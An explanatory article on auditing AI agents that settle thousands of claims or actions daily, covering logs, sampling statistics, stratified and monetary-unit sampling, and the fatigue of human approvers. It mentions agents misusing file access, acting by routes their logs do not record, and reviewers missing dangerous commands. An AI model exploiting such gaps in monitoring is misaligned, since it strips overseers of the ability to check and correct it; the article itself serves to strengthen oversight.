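# Auditing AI agents that make thousands of decisions a day

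## What is an audit of decisions, and what do its usual controls assume?

An audit is a structured check in which an independent person compares a statement with evidence and reaches a conclusion about it. In the best-known kind, a company states that its accounts fairly represent its finances, and an outside accountant examines invoices, contracts and bank statements before signing an opinion. Organisations audit decisions in much the same way. A bank may check whether its staff followed its rules when granting loans, and an insurer may check whether its claims handlers paid what its policies required. AI systems now make some of these decisions, thousands of them a day, but the methods for checking them were developed for human staff.

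### The parts of an audit

The claim is the statement that the audit tests. The criteria are the rules for deciding whether the claim is true, such as an accounting standard or the terms of an insurance policy. The evidence is anything that helps to decide this, which in practice is mostly records. The auditor is someone who did not make the decisions and does not answer to the people who did.

ISAE 3000, the international standard for audits of matters other than past financial statements, has the auditor ask before starting whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this test to AI. It defines a claim as auditable once someone has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching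 a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these.

Zhao considers a more tractable case, a firm that says "a person approves every external email". An auditor can check a narrower claim, that every email with an attachment that the AI system sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of a named policy, which requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand. This version leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch at once.

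The auditor can then conclude that the records support the claim, contradict it, or lack something needed to decide. Supporting a claim is much harder than contradicting it. One email shown to have gone out without approval contradicts the March claim, but supporting it requires evidence that the records captured every email and that each one conformed.

### Three ordinary controls

Most checking happens outside formal audits, through process controls, which are checks built into how an organisation works.

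Sampling is the cheapest of the usual controls. For example, a supervisor at an insurer checks one in ten of the files that a claims handler closed that week against the policy. *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion piece by the programme executive Matthew Arthurs in Insurance Thought Leadership, describes how, when people did the work, a supervisor could read a meaningful part of an employee's output, notice patterns, coach the employee and follow up the exceptions. The supervisor can also use the sample to estimate how often the handler goes wrong in the unread files, though the quality of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and how rare the error is.

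Four-eyes review requires a second person to approve a decision before it takes effect. When a bank clerk enters a €200,000 transfer, for example, the money isn't sent until a colleague has checked the payee and the amount and released it. This control can stop mistakes that sampling could find only afterwards. Some companies already apply it to AI. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, in which seven AI agents handle steps such as coverage checks and fraud detection on simple claims, and a person makes the final decision to pay.

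In a periodic outside audit, an accounting firm comes in at year-end, tests a selection of the year's transactions, asks the company's bank to confirm balances directly, and signs an opinion that covers the whole year. Regulators also send examiners to insurers. Outside auditors are the most independent of anyone in this list and usually have the least contact with daily work.

### Agents, harnesses and logs

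An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as paying a claim or sending an email, rather than only producing text. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, identifies this ability to act on connected systems as the important difference from earlier generative AI. It dates the sharp rise in agent deployment to 2025.

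The language model inside an agent only writes text. A second piece of software, the harness, turns that text into action. Suppose a customer claims for a broken windscreen. The harness gives the model the claim form and a list of the programs it may use. The model writes a request to look up the customer's policy, and the harness runs the look-up and returns the result. After a few such rounds, the model writes a payment request with the claim number, payee and amount. The harness passes it to the payment program, which sends the money. Each of these requests is a tool call, and the details that determine what it will do, such as the payee and amount, are its arguments.

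A log is a list of events, one entry for each, and the harness usually writes it. In Zhao's email example, an entry gives the agent's version, the user it worked for, the tool, the recipient, a code that identifies the attachment, and the time to the second. An auditor who arrives six months later may have little other evidence. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events. This requirement applies from December 2027 for some uses and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle any particular claim.

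### An insurer with 5,000 claims a day

A hypothetical insurer, with figures invented to keep the arithmetic simple, uses an agent that settles 5,000 claims a day. The agent makes an ordinary error in 2% of its decisions, such as applying the wrong deductible and paying a customer €40 too little. In 1 decision out of 10,000, it makes a severe wrongful decision, such as refusing a valid claim for a house that burned down.

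At these rates, the agent makes about 100 ordinary errors a day and one severe wrongful decision every two days. If it works every day of the year, it settles 1,825,000 claims and gets roughly 180 of them severely wrong.

The two kinds of error need separate treatment. The insurer could meet an overall error limit of 3% every month and still make those 180 severe errors. An overall error rate therefore doesn't show how often the agent makes severe errors, which matter most to people like the family with the burned house. In a model bulletin summarised by Insurance Thought Leadership, US state insurance regulators likewise want an insurer's controls to match the potential harm to consumers.

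Companies already report volumes of this order. Ping An's *Technology Enablement as a Core Engine of Service Innovation* reports that the Chinese group's AI settled nearly one million non-auto insurance claims from end to end in 2025, or about 2,700 a day. According to Ping An's *Insights, Events and Videos*, 59% of its life insurance claims in the first half of 2026 went through a quick service with a review that the group says takes one minute. The group does not specify whether language-model agents or older kinds of automation settle the claims, so these figures are better evidence of the pace of automated decisions than of who or what is making them.

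Ramp, an American finance software company, says explicitly that it uses agents. Ramp (2025) counted 26,146,619 decisions by its AI in October 2025, or about 843,000 a day, across more than $10 billion of customers' spending. But Ramp does not define a decision, and the total may well mix trivial steps with weighty ones. A narrower figure from the same announcement is easier to interpret. One agent, which enforces companies' spending policies, stopped 511,157 transactions that month. That is about 16,500 a day, more than three times the number of claims the invented insurer has. Ramp also advertises that its agents refer only 10–15% of expenses to a person. All of these figures come from companies promoting their own products, so they are decent evidence of volume but very weak evidence of quality.

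Allianz has not gone this far in German pet insurance. Its *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025, and the system sends uncertain cases to a human expert.

### What the controls take for granted

Sampling, second approval and the yearly audit all lean on facts about human staff that nobody had much reason to write down.

The usual controls assume that people make decisions slowly enough for others to check them. A claims handler closes perhaps twenty files a day, so a supervisor can read a fair share of them and a colleague can look properly at each one before it goes out. In a hypothetical example from Insurance Thought Leadership, an insurer's output rises from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 when it adopts AI, while the review team stays the same size. If that team reads 100 files a week, its coverage drops from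 10% to 2%, but the insurer can still truthfully say that humans review the decisions. If an agent made 5,000 decisions a day, reading them all at ten minutes each would take more than 800 hours of work a day, or about a hundred full-time reviewers.

People also make different mistakes. One clerk misreads dates and another misplaces decimal points, so a second reviewer can catch what the first missed, and one handler's mistakes mostly stay in that handler's own files. Mistakes that two decision makers or reviewers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and the more of them there are, the less a second approval helps. When one agent settles every claim, it can repeat the same misreading of a policy clause in every claim the clause applies to, and a reviewer built on a similar model may misread it too.

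An auditor who tests transactions from March and June and then signs an opinion on the whole year is assuming that staff behaved in much the same way in November. That assumption is usually reasonable for people, because habits change slowly and a department rarely changes all of its habits at once. But a new model version, a reworded instruction or an extra tool can change an AI agent's behaviour overnight, in every decision it makes.

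The last assumption is that a decision leaves evidence in several independent places. It is the easiest to overlook because nobody sets out to create that evidence. When a human handler settles a claim, there are traces in the handler's notes, the customer's inbox, the bank's statement and the memory of a colleague who discussed the case. An auditor can compare these, and a handler who wanted to hide a bad decision would have to conceal or change all of them. As Zhao observes, an agent's log has no independent counterpart by default, so the only detailed account of what the agent did may be one that its own software wrote.

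An agent can break all four assumptions, but it does not have to. In Allianz's Project Nemo, people confirm the payouts, which limits how fast they can be made. A bank normally has its own record of a payment, whatever the agent's harness recorded. How much protection the usual controls still give depends on how a company builds the system around its agent, and especially on who else keeps records.

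### Integrity and completeness

A record's integrity is easy to confuse with its completeness. A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since its author wrote it, and it is complete if it includes everything that happened.

Zhao's hypothetical email case shows that a log can pass every integrity check and still be incomplete. The firm gives the auditor a log containing three emails. The log is digitally signed, and a hash chain links each entry to the one before, so an altered entry would no longer fit. Every check passes. But all the firm's external mail also goes through a gateway, a separate system that keeps its own list, and that list shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account. The signature and hash chain protect only the entries in the log, and the fourth email has no entry.

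A log can also be complete but lack integrity, as this one would if it had listed all four emails and someone had later altered the recipient of one. Even an unaltered entry can be false if the harness recorded it incorrectly. Financial auditors have long treated some of these questions separately. ISA 315, an international auditing standard, distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events really happened) from completeness (the record includes every event). To test completeness, an auditor starts from an outside source, such as a third-party confirmation, and traces it into the books, because reading the books alone won't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

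The gateway's list does not establish whether the agent sent the fourth email either. The agent may have sent it by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao's verdict on that email is "undecidable" until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program sent the message, identifies the sender.

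## What can a sample of an agent's decisions show, and what does it miss?

Suppose the insurer's log is complete and accurate, unlike the one in Zhao's email case. A reviewer who opens a claim file can then see what the agent did. The remaining problem is volume, because 5,000 new files arrive every day. Say the insurer pays people to read 60 randomly chosen files a day. At ten minutes a file, that takes ten hours, a little more than one full-time job.

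The insurer might use those files to estimate how common an error is, such as the share of customers who had the wrong deductible, or to find and correct individual bad decisions, such as the refused claim for the burned house. A random sample is good for the first purpose but poor for the second, however careful the reviewers are.

### Estimating how common an error is

Suppose reviewers read n randomly chosen decisions and a share p of them turn out to be wrong. At the usual 95% level, the margin of error on either side of p is about

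1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If reviewers find 20 errors in a random sample of 1,000 decisions, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 2.9%. If they repeated the sampling and review many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.

The total number of decisions, N, does not appear in this formula, because each random draw has a 2-in-100 chance of hitting an error however many decisions there are. N matters only through a correction, √((N − n)/(N − 1)), which multiplies the margin and shrinks it when the sample is a large part of the whole. For 1,000 decisions out of 100,000, the correction is 0.995, which changes almost nothing. It is even closer to 1 for 1,000 out of the insurer's 1,825,000 a year, or out of the 26 million that Ramp counted in October 2025. Going from 100,000 decisions to 26 million cuts the sampled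 share from 1% to 0.004% but widens the margin by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

Financial auditors have long relied on the fact that population size usually has little effect on the sample size they need. *AS 2315*, a standard dating from 1983, is used by the PCAOB, the US regulator that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It states that the number of items in the population has "virtually no effect on sample size unless population is very small". IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530, Audit Sampling* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard ISA 530, describes the effect as "negligible".

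A more precise estimate costs more, because the insurer has to review four times as many files to halve the margin of error. Reviewing 4,000 files gives a margin of about 0.4 percentage points. But reviewing 60 files a day adds up to 1,800 in a 30-day month, which is enough to estimate a 2% error rate to within about 0.6 points. If the insurer has set an overall error limit of 3%, it needs little more than one reviewer to check every month whether the agent stays within that limit.

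### The argument over percentages

A common complaint about human review of AI is that the reviewed share keeps shrinking. In Insurance Thought Leadership, Matthew Arthurs gives the hypothetical example of an insurer whose output grows from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000, and supposes that the reviewed share might fall from 10% to 5%.

As an objection to the estimate, this is contradicted by his own numbers. The sample grows from 100 files (10% of 1,000) to 250 (5% of 5,000). At an error rate of 2%, the margin of error narrows from roughly 2.6 percentage points to 1.7, so the insurer knows its error rate more precisely. Even if the team kept checking 100 files a week and its share fell to 2%, the margin would only widen to about 2.7 points.

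The percentage reviewed does, however, measure the chance that a reviewer reads any particular bad decision. With 1,000 decisions a week and 100 reviews, reviewers see about 2 of the 20 errors, and 18 go uncorrected. With 5,000 decisions and the same 100 reviews, they still see about 2, and 98 go uncorrected. The insurer knows the error rate almost as well as before, but the review is only a fifth as likely to correct a particular customer's wrong decision.

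Arthurs objects to treating a sample of decisions as a system for governing them, not to sampling itself. He argues that an audit percentage means little apart from the decision being audited, and the arithmetic supports him. A 2% sample is more than enough to estimate how often the agent gets a deductible wrong. But it gives almost no protection to a family whose house has burned down, because their claim would probably not be in the sample.

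### Finding a rare severe decision

The chance of finding something rare follows from a short calculation. If a share p of decisions are severely wrong, one random draw misses them with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, n of them all miss with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The detection probability, the chance of finding at least one, is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

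When an event is rare, the probability of seeing it at least once grows slowly with the number of decisions sampled. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, gives the example of an event with a 1-in-100 chance of occurring in each trial. The probability that it occurs at least once in 96 independent trials is only 0.62.

The insurer's severe decisions are a hundred times rarer than that, at 1 in 10,000. Sixty reviews have a 0.6% chance of including at least one, and a month of reviews has a 16% chance. Over a year, or 21,900 reviews, the chance rises to about 89%.

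The 89% is the chance of finding at least one severe decision. The 21,900 reviews cover 1.2% of the year's 1,825,000 decisions, so the reviewers can expect to read about two of the roughly 180 severe ones. The family with the burned house has a 1.2% chance that a reviewer opens its file. Each severe decision has a 98.8% chance of being missed, so the chance of missing all 180 is 0.988 to the power of 180, or about 11%, which leaves the 89%.

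A 95% probability of detection requires 29,956 reviews. That is about six days of the agent's entire output and about 5,000 hours of reading. At 60 files a day, the reviews would take more than sixteen months.

| Share of decisions that are bad | Reviews for 95% detection | Reviews for 99% detection | Days to reach 95% at 60 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 17 | 1 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 1 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 5 |
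| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 500 |

Whether random review can work depends mostly on how common the failure is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes audits of how well people understand the output of automated AI research, considers a failure rate of 25%. At that rate, 17 audits a quarter have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, which triggers closer scrutiny. The plan is sensible for a failure that common, but the insurer would need 46,050 reviews for the same chance of finding a failure that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 decisions.

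### What a clean sample proves

Now suppose that reviewers read n files and find no severe decision at all. It would be wrong to conclude that there are none, but high rates are now implausible, because a high rate would probably have shown up. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) derives the necessary sample size from this condition, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Solving it for p gives

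p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. If 300 draws contain no cases, the upper bound is about 1%, and if 3,000 draws contain none, it is about 0.1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives 2,995 as the exact number of draws for a 0.1% bound, and uses the calculation to bound how often a detector of AI-written text raises a false alarm.

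Auditors also use the rule of three, although AS 2315 does not name it. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor can tolerate a 5% rate of departures from a control. If a sample of 60 items contains no departures, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. This matches the rule, since three divided by 60 is 5%. If the sample contains two or more departures, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high.

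For rare events, the upper bound stays high even when reviewers find none. If the insurer's reviewers checked 21,900 files in a year and found no severe decisions, the bound would be 3/21,900, or about 1.4 in 10,000. That would still allow 250 severe decisions among the year's 1,825,000. To support a claim of fewer than 1 in 100,000, or about 18 a year, the insurer would need 300,000 reviews with no severe decisions. Smaller samples leave much more uncertainty. In the tests of AI agents reported in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), when a task caused no damage in eight runs, the 95% interval for its damage rate still reached 37%.

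A reported rate of "0%" is hard to interpret by itself because zero out of 60 and zero out of 60,000 both give 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examined how AI developers report test results at or near zero, argues that even a count can be interpreted only with its sampling rule, the behaviour being tested for and the definition of an error.

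The auditor also has to fix the sample size in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions* points out that an auditor who decides when to stop by looking at the results needs a different, sequential method. Otherwise, the insurer could stop reading whenever its record looked good.

### What breaks the formula

All of these numbers depend on random and independent draws, a steady error rate, and a reviewer who recognises a bad decision on sight. Any of these assumptions may not hold for an AI agent.

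Even if all 180 severe decisions concern large home claims, the detection probability stays at 89% as long as reviewers pick each file at random from the whole year, since every file has the same chance of selection. The probability falls when reviewers pick files in groups. A reviewer might save time by opening ten claims from the same storm together, and the agent may have got either all ten right or all ten wrong. In this extreme case, ten files provide only as much information as one, so 21,900 reviews amount to 2,190 independent ones, and the detection probability drops to about 20%.

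*Comprehension Audits* states that its table assumes independence. *Two Conformal Constructions* notes that test documents can invalidate the calculation if they share an author or if their prompts derive from a common source. One agent settles all of the insurer's claims, so files from the same storm or the same repair shop are unlikely to be independent.

IAASA's text gives a similar reason to distrust blocks of neighbouring items, which tend to resemble each other and differ from items elsewhere. If the insurer got its 30,000 files by reading six full consecutive days of output, it would mainly learn about those six days.

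When a fault starts on a particular day, the harm it causes depends on how soon someone reviews the sample. Suppose that on 1 July a new model version starts treating burst pipes as flood damage, which the policy excludes, and wrongly refuses 300 claims a day, or 6% of all decisions. A random sample of 60 decisions from the first day would have a 98% chance of including at least one of these refusals. But if the team doesn't read July's files until August, the agent will already have refused 9,300 valid claims, and a larger sample in August would not change that. Rarer faults take longer to find even when review is prompt. If the new version wrongly refused 10 claims a day, a team reviewing 60 decisions a day would need 25 days to have a 95% chance of finding one, and by then 250 customers would have had a wrongful refusal.

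A clean sample from January to June is evidence only about the version of the agent that ran in those months. The PCAOB says auditors should ideally use a selection method that can pick items from the entire period under audit. For an agent, it makes sense to treat each new version as the start of a new period and restart the count.

Errors are easier to trace when they share a cause. Under ISA 530, an auditor who notices that several errors have something in common, such as a product line or a period of time, may identify every item with that feature and extend the tests to all of them. A single burst-pipe refusal in the sample could lead the insurer to all 9,300, because it can search its records for burst pipes after 1 July. The standard also lets the auditor dismiss an error as a one-off only if additional tests establish with a high degree of certainty that it does not represent the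 rest. Finding one or two of the 180 severe decisions therefore does little to help the auditor find the others unless they share a cause.

A reviewer can also read a wrong decision and not recognise the error. Suppose the agent refused the burned-house claim because an investigator's report on another house had ended up in the file. The refusal is consistent with the file and the policy, so it looks correct. If a reviewer recognises a bad decision with probability c, the detection probability becomes 1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ. If c is one half, the insurer's 89% falls to about 67%. If c is zero, the detection probability is zero, even if the reviewer reads all 5,000 files a day.

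Auditors call this non-sampling risk, as opposed to the sampling risk that comes from reading only some of the items. AS 2315 warns that an auditor may test every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. (The PCAOB has amended that paragraph with effect from 15 December 2026.)

A reviewer who recognizes a fault may still not report it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models the value of an AI audit review as the product of the chance that the reviewer catches a fault, the chance that they then report it, and a factor for the evidence. In the model, the reporting chance is 0.6, 0.9 or 1, depending on the reviewer's independence, and 0 when the reviewer and the reviewed are the same. With a catch rate of one half and a reporting chance of 0.6, the insurer's 89% would fall to 48%. These inputs are assumed, not measured, and the model has no term for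 false alarms, so a reviewer who flagged every file would look perfect. Still, the model shows why a bigger sample does little to make up for a poor reviewer.

### Stratified sampling

An insurer that knows where severe errors are likely can do much better with stratified sampling than with a single sample drawn from all the decisions. It divides the decisions into groups, called strata, and samples each group separately. The strata might include large home claims, small home claims and car claims.

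Suppose the insurer receives 50 large home claims a day, 1% of its volume, and all the severe errors fall among them. The severe error rate is then 1 in 100 within that group, compared with 1 in 10,000 overall. If reviewers spend half their daily reviews on these claims, they read 30 of the 50 and have a 95% chance of finding at least one severe error within ten days. Plain random sampling with the same total number of reviews needs sixteen months to reach that chance. Over a year, reviewers read about 110 of the severe errors, or 60%, instead of the two they would read with random sampling.

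Stratification can also make estimates more precise. According to ISA 530, when the items within each group are similar, the auditor can take a smaller total sample without increasing sampling risk. Auditors often group items by value. In the standard's example, 20% of the items make up 90% of an account balance, so the auditor can sample those items and draw a separate conclusion about that 90%.

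The results from one stratum apply only to that stratum, so to get an overall figure, the insurer has to weight each stratum's error rate by that stratum's share of all decisions. If it pooled the 30 large home claims with 30 others without weighting them, it would report a severe error rate of about 0.5%, which is fifty times too high.

The larger drawback is that the insurer has to guess correctly where severe faults will occur. Each review of a large home claim leaves one fewer for other claims, so if the agent has developed a severe fault in travel claims, the insurer will take longer to find it.

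*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) simulated an AI system with varying degrees of degradation, using a set of questions called GPQA, and compared ways of searching for the failures. Adaptive methods, which choose the next case based on earlier results, substantially outperformed stratified sampling and another plan fixed in advance. The fixed plans had little power to uncover the failures, so the system frequently passed. According to the paper, such a pass is mathematically correct, but people may mistake it for evidence that the system is robust. The faults were artificial, so the size of the advantage may differ for insurance claims. Adaptive methods probably still have an advantage there, because an auditor who draws up the groups beforehand can only use what they already suspect.

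*Comprehension Audits* recommends selecting some cases because of warning signs, such as automated metrics that suggest nobody reviewed the work properly, and others at random or by stratum to follow trends. The random portion is easy to cut when money is short because it finds fewer problems per hour. But only the random portion can reveal a kind of error nobody was looking for, and unpredictable selection may discourage people from hiding things.

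### Monetary-unit sampling

Financial auditors often care more about the amount of money affected by mistakes than about the number of mistakes. Monetary-unit sampling therefore samples individual euros rather than payments. The auditor adds all the payments into a running total, draws euros from it, and examines the payments that contain them.

Say the insurer's agent pays out €5 million a day and reviewers can read 60 files. Dividing €5 million by 60 gives an interval of about €83,000. The reviewers choose a random starting point in the first €83,000, then take every 83,000th euro. Any payment larger than the interval is certain to contain a chosen euro. A payment of €40,000 has roughly an even chance, and a €200 windscreen claim has about 1 chance in 400.

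Monetary unit sampling automatically directs effort to the large payments, so the auditor doesn't have to decide where one stratum ends and the next begins. According to ISA 530, this can also reduce the sample size, and the conclusion is stated as a monetary amount. If the agent repeatedly paid twice for expensive repairs, this method would be a good way to find out.

Monetary-unit sampling of payments finds overpayments, but it can never select a complete refusal. The agent refused the claim for the burned house, and a payment of €0 contains no euros to draw. The insurer can fix this by sampling from the amounts customers claimed instead of the amounts paid, which makes a refused claim for €300,000 certain to be selected. Even then, the method will rarely select small claims, so most of the agent's 100 ordinary errors a day, at about €40 each, would go unread, although they affect far more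 customers than the severe ones.

Monetary-unit sampling is also an exception to the principle that the size of the whole hardly affects the sample size needed. According to ISA 530, the sample has to grow with the total value unless the auditor accepts a proportionally larger monetary error.

### When the standards prefer testing every item

Auditing standards allow auditors to sample, but auditors must be able to justify that choice. Under the PCAOB's AS 2315, they may accept some uncertainty after weighing the time and money needed to examine everything against the harm of a wrong conclusion. If these factors do not justify any uncertainty, "the only alternative is to examine all of the data", which the PCAOB considers seldom necessary for a whole set of accounts.

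For particular items it is more common. Auditors should individually examine those for which they do not think sampling risk is acceptable, for instance because one error could by itself exceed what they can tolerate. These items then leave the pool from which the sample comes. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, on audit evidence, lists three situations in which an auditor might test everything:

- The population consists of a few items of large value.
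- There is a significant risk, and other ways of selecting items do not give enough evidence.
- The auditor can automate the test effectively and apply it to the whole population.

ISA 530 adds that testing everything, or taking a large sample, may be appropriate when the auditor expects a high level of misstatement. A middle course is to test every item with a chosen characteristic, such as all payments above a certain amount. Under AS 1105, the auditor cannot project results from such a selection onto the remaining items.

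The standards leave sample sizes to the auditor's judgement. The FRC, which regulates auditors in the UK, found in a review of audit sampling that firms did not document the key judgements behind their sample sizes well enough. The IAASB, the international standard-setter, is revising its rules on evidence in ISA 330, 500 and 520, but not ISA 530, which covers sampling. IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* invites comments on the new versions until 15 December 2026, and IAASB's *Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2027 as the target for the final texts. New Zealand reissued its edition of ISA 530 in February 2026 as XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 530, Audit Sampling* (2026), which has the same definitions of sampling and non-sampling risk as the Irish text.

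These standards exist to protect readers of financial statements, which limits how far an insurer can rely on them. The tolerable error is usually an amount of money in the accounts. A large insurer could wrongly refuse 180 claims in a year without making its accounts materially wrong, and its financial auditor might have no reason to look for those refusals. The insurer would have to decide for itself to accept no sampling risk for wrongful refusals of this kind.

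If it does, the extra work may be modest. Suppose the agent refuses 5 of the 50 large home claims each day. A person can read all five in under an hour, and would see every case like the burned house instead of 1.2% of them. Software can recalculate the deductible on all 5,000 claims, which is the third situation on the PCAOB's list. Recalculation cannot settle whether a fire was accidental, and it is harder to say whether AI reviewers could judge such questions across every file.

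An auditor who tests 100% of a population through data analytics still provides no more than reasonable assurance, according to guidance from ISCA, Singapore's accountancy body. A misfiled report can still mislead the reviewer of the five refusals. The list of claims to read in full covers only the kinds of severe error that the insurer thought of. If the agent sends a customer's medical records to the wrong address while settling a €90 travel claim, that claim won't be on the list, and the insurer has to rely on random sampling and its 1.2%.

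## Does a second reviewer still catch errors at high volume?

In four-eyes review, a second person reviews every decision before it takes effect, while sampling covers only the files picked at random. A €90 travel claim gets the same review as a claim for a burned house.

If each review takes three minutes, checking a day's 5,000 decisions takes 250 hours. Three minutes allows a quick look instead of the ten-minute read assumed for the sample. A reviewer who spends seven hours a day on files can check 140 decisions, so the insurer needs about 36 reviewers on every day the agent works.

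Each of the insurer's 36 reviewers would see 140 decisions a day. About three of these would contain an ordinary error, and a severe error would appear roughly once every 70 working days. A perfect reviewer would approve 98% of decisions and would have to stay alert all day for the few that are wrong.

### Reviewers approve more and comment less

The best field evidence on how people handle such a job comes from software. AI agents, like human programmers, now submit pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project that somebody else reviews before they go in. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. These people produced 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. The researchers compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews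 with the latest tenth.

| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The percentages in the first two rows don't add up to 100 because a reviewer can also comment without deciding. Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments fell by 22%. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

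Reviewers' approval rate rose for agents' code but not for human code. Yu and colleagues also collected reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' changes and 37.8% of the humans'. By June, the approval rate for human code had dropped to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents' code. The gap looks wider in July, but the human figure for that month comes from only 207 reviews.

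Reviewers may have approved more and commented less because the agents got better. Yu and colleagues concede that they had no direct measure of code quality and that all four of the main agents received updates during 2025. They still lean towards habituation, meaning that people inspect less after many uneventful approvals, partly because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. But a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on anyway, which weakens that argument. Their model of approval, which included both a reviewer's experience and the calendar date, provides stronger evidence. Experience accounted for the rise in approvals and the date added little, whereas better code should have produced an effect of date. However, a reviewer's experience grows as the calendar advances, so the two effects are hard to separate. The study is good evidence that scrutiny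 fell, but it doesn't show how many errors got through as a result.

Testing whether reviewers still catch errors requires showing them decisions known to be bad. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its coding agent would by default rely on an automatic check instead of asking users to approve each action. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission requests, and manual review can become habitual. The 97% proves little by itself, because a high approval rate can be correct when most decisions are sound. A perfect reviewer at the insurer, for example, would approve 98%. The test behind the change is more informative. According to the website Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automatic check blocked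 89%, and its rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, and catch rates alone can't show which reviewer is better because they leave out false alarms. A developer who clicks through requests in the middle of other work is also not much like a trained claims reviewer. The decline within a session is still worrying for the insurer, because at three minutes a decision, its reviewers would pass their fiftieth after two and a half hours.

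Approvers miss errors partly because they are bored, but also because they often can't see what they are approving. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. User review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a user who approves a command to run a set-up script approves whatever code is inside it. A claims reviewer who sees only a claim number, an amount and the agent's one-line reason is in much the same position.

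### When more review is less safe

If attention runs out, each routine decision that a reviewer has to approve uses up some of what the dangerous one will need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, put this into a model. A program called a guard gives each action that an agent proposes a risk score. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a person. The person is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews and then tires:

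reliability at review ℓ = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with every review after the first C, to a minimum of 20%. With C at 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

Lowering the threshold now means that the guard misses fewer dangerous actions but the tired reviewer misses more. Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to classify, and looked for the threshold that let the fewest dangerous ones through.

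| Reviews before the person tires (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, sending everything to the reviewer was worse than sending about two-thirds. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people, and the paper acknowledges that a reviewer who gets steadily worse with load will produce this pattern almost automatically. The high percentages also reflect a weak guard and a difficult set of actions. The model is useful for thinking about the trade-off.

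On the same curve with C at 50, each of the insurer's reviewers would catch about 60% of the bad decisions in a day's 140, if the bad ones arrive evenly through the day. The insurer could instead send reviewers only the 1,800 riskiest-looking decisions, 50 each, and they would catch every bad one among them. Selective review is then safer if the risk score puts more than 60% of all bad decisions into those 1,800, which are 36% of the total. The insurer would have to test whether a real score can do that. In Turan's data, the guard could avoid missing dangerous actions only by sending nearly everything to a person.

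### Sign-off in name only at Cigna

A second approval can also become a formality, with reviewers signing decisions they haven't checked. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the insurer Cigna refused certain claims. Its PXDX system used an algorithm to flag any test or procedure that didn't match a list of diagnoses that justified it. Former employees said doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign fifty.

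According to internal documents seen by ProPublica, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 5,000 a day, the same volume as the invented insurer's. The doctors would have spent about 100 hours in total, compared with 15,000 hours if they had taken three minutes per claim.

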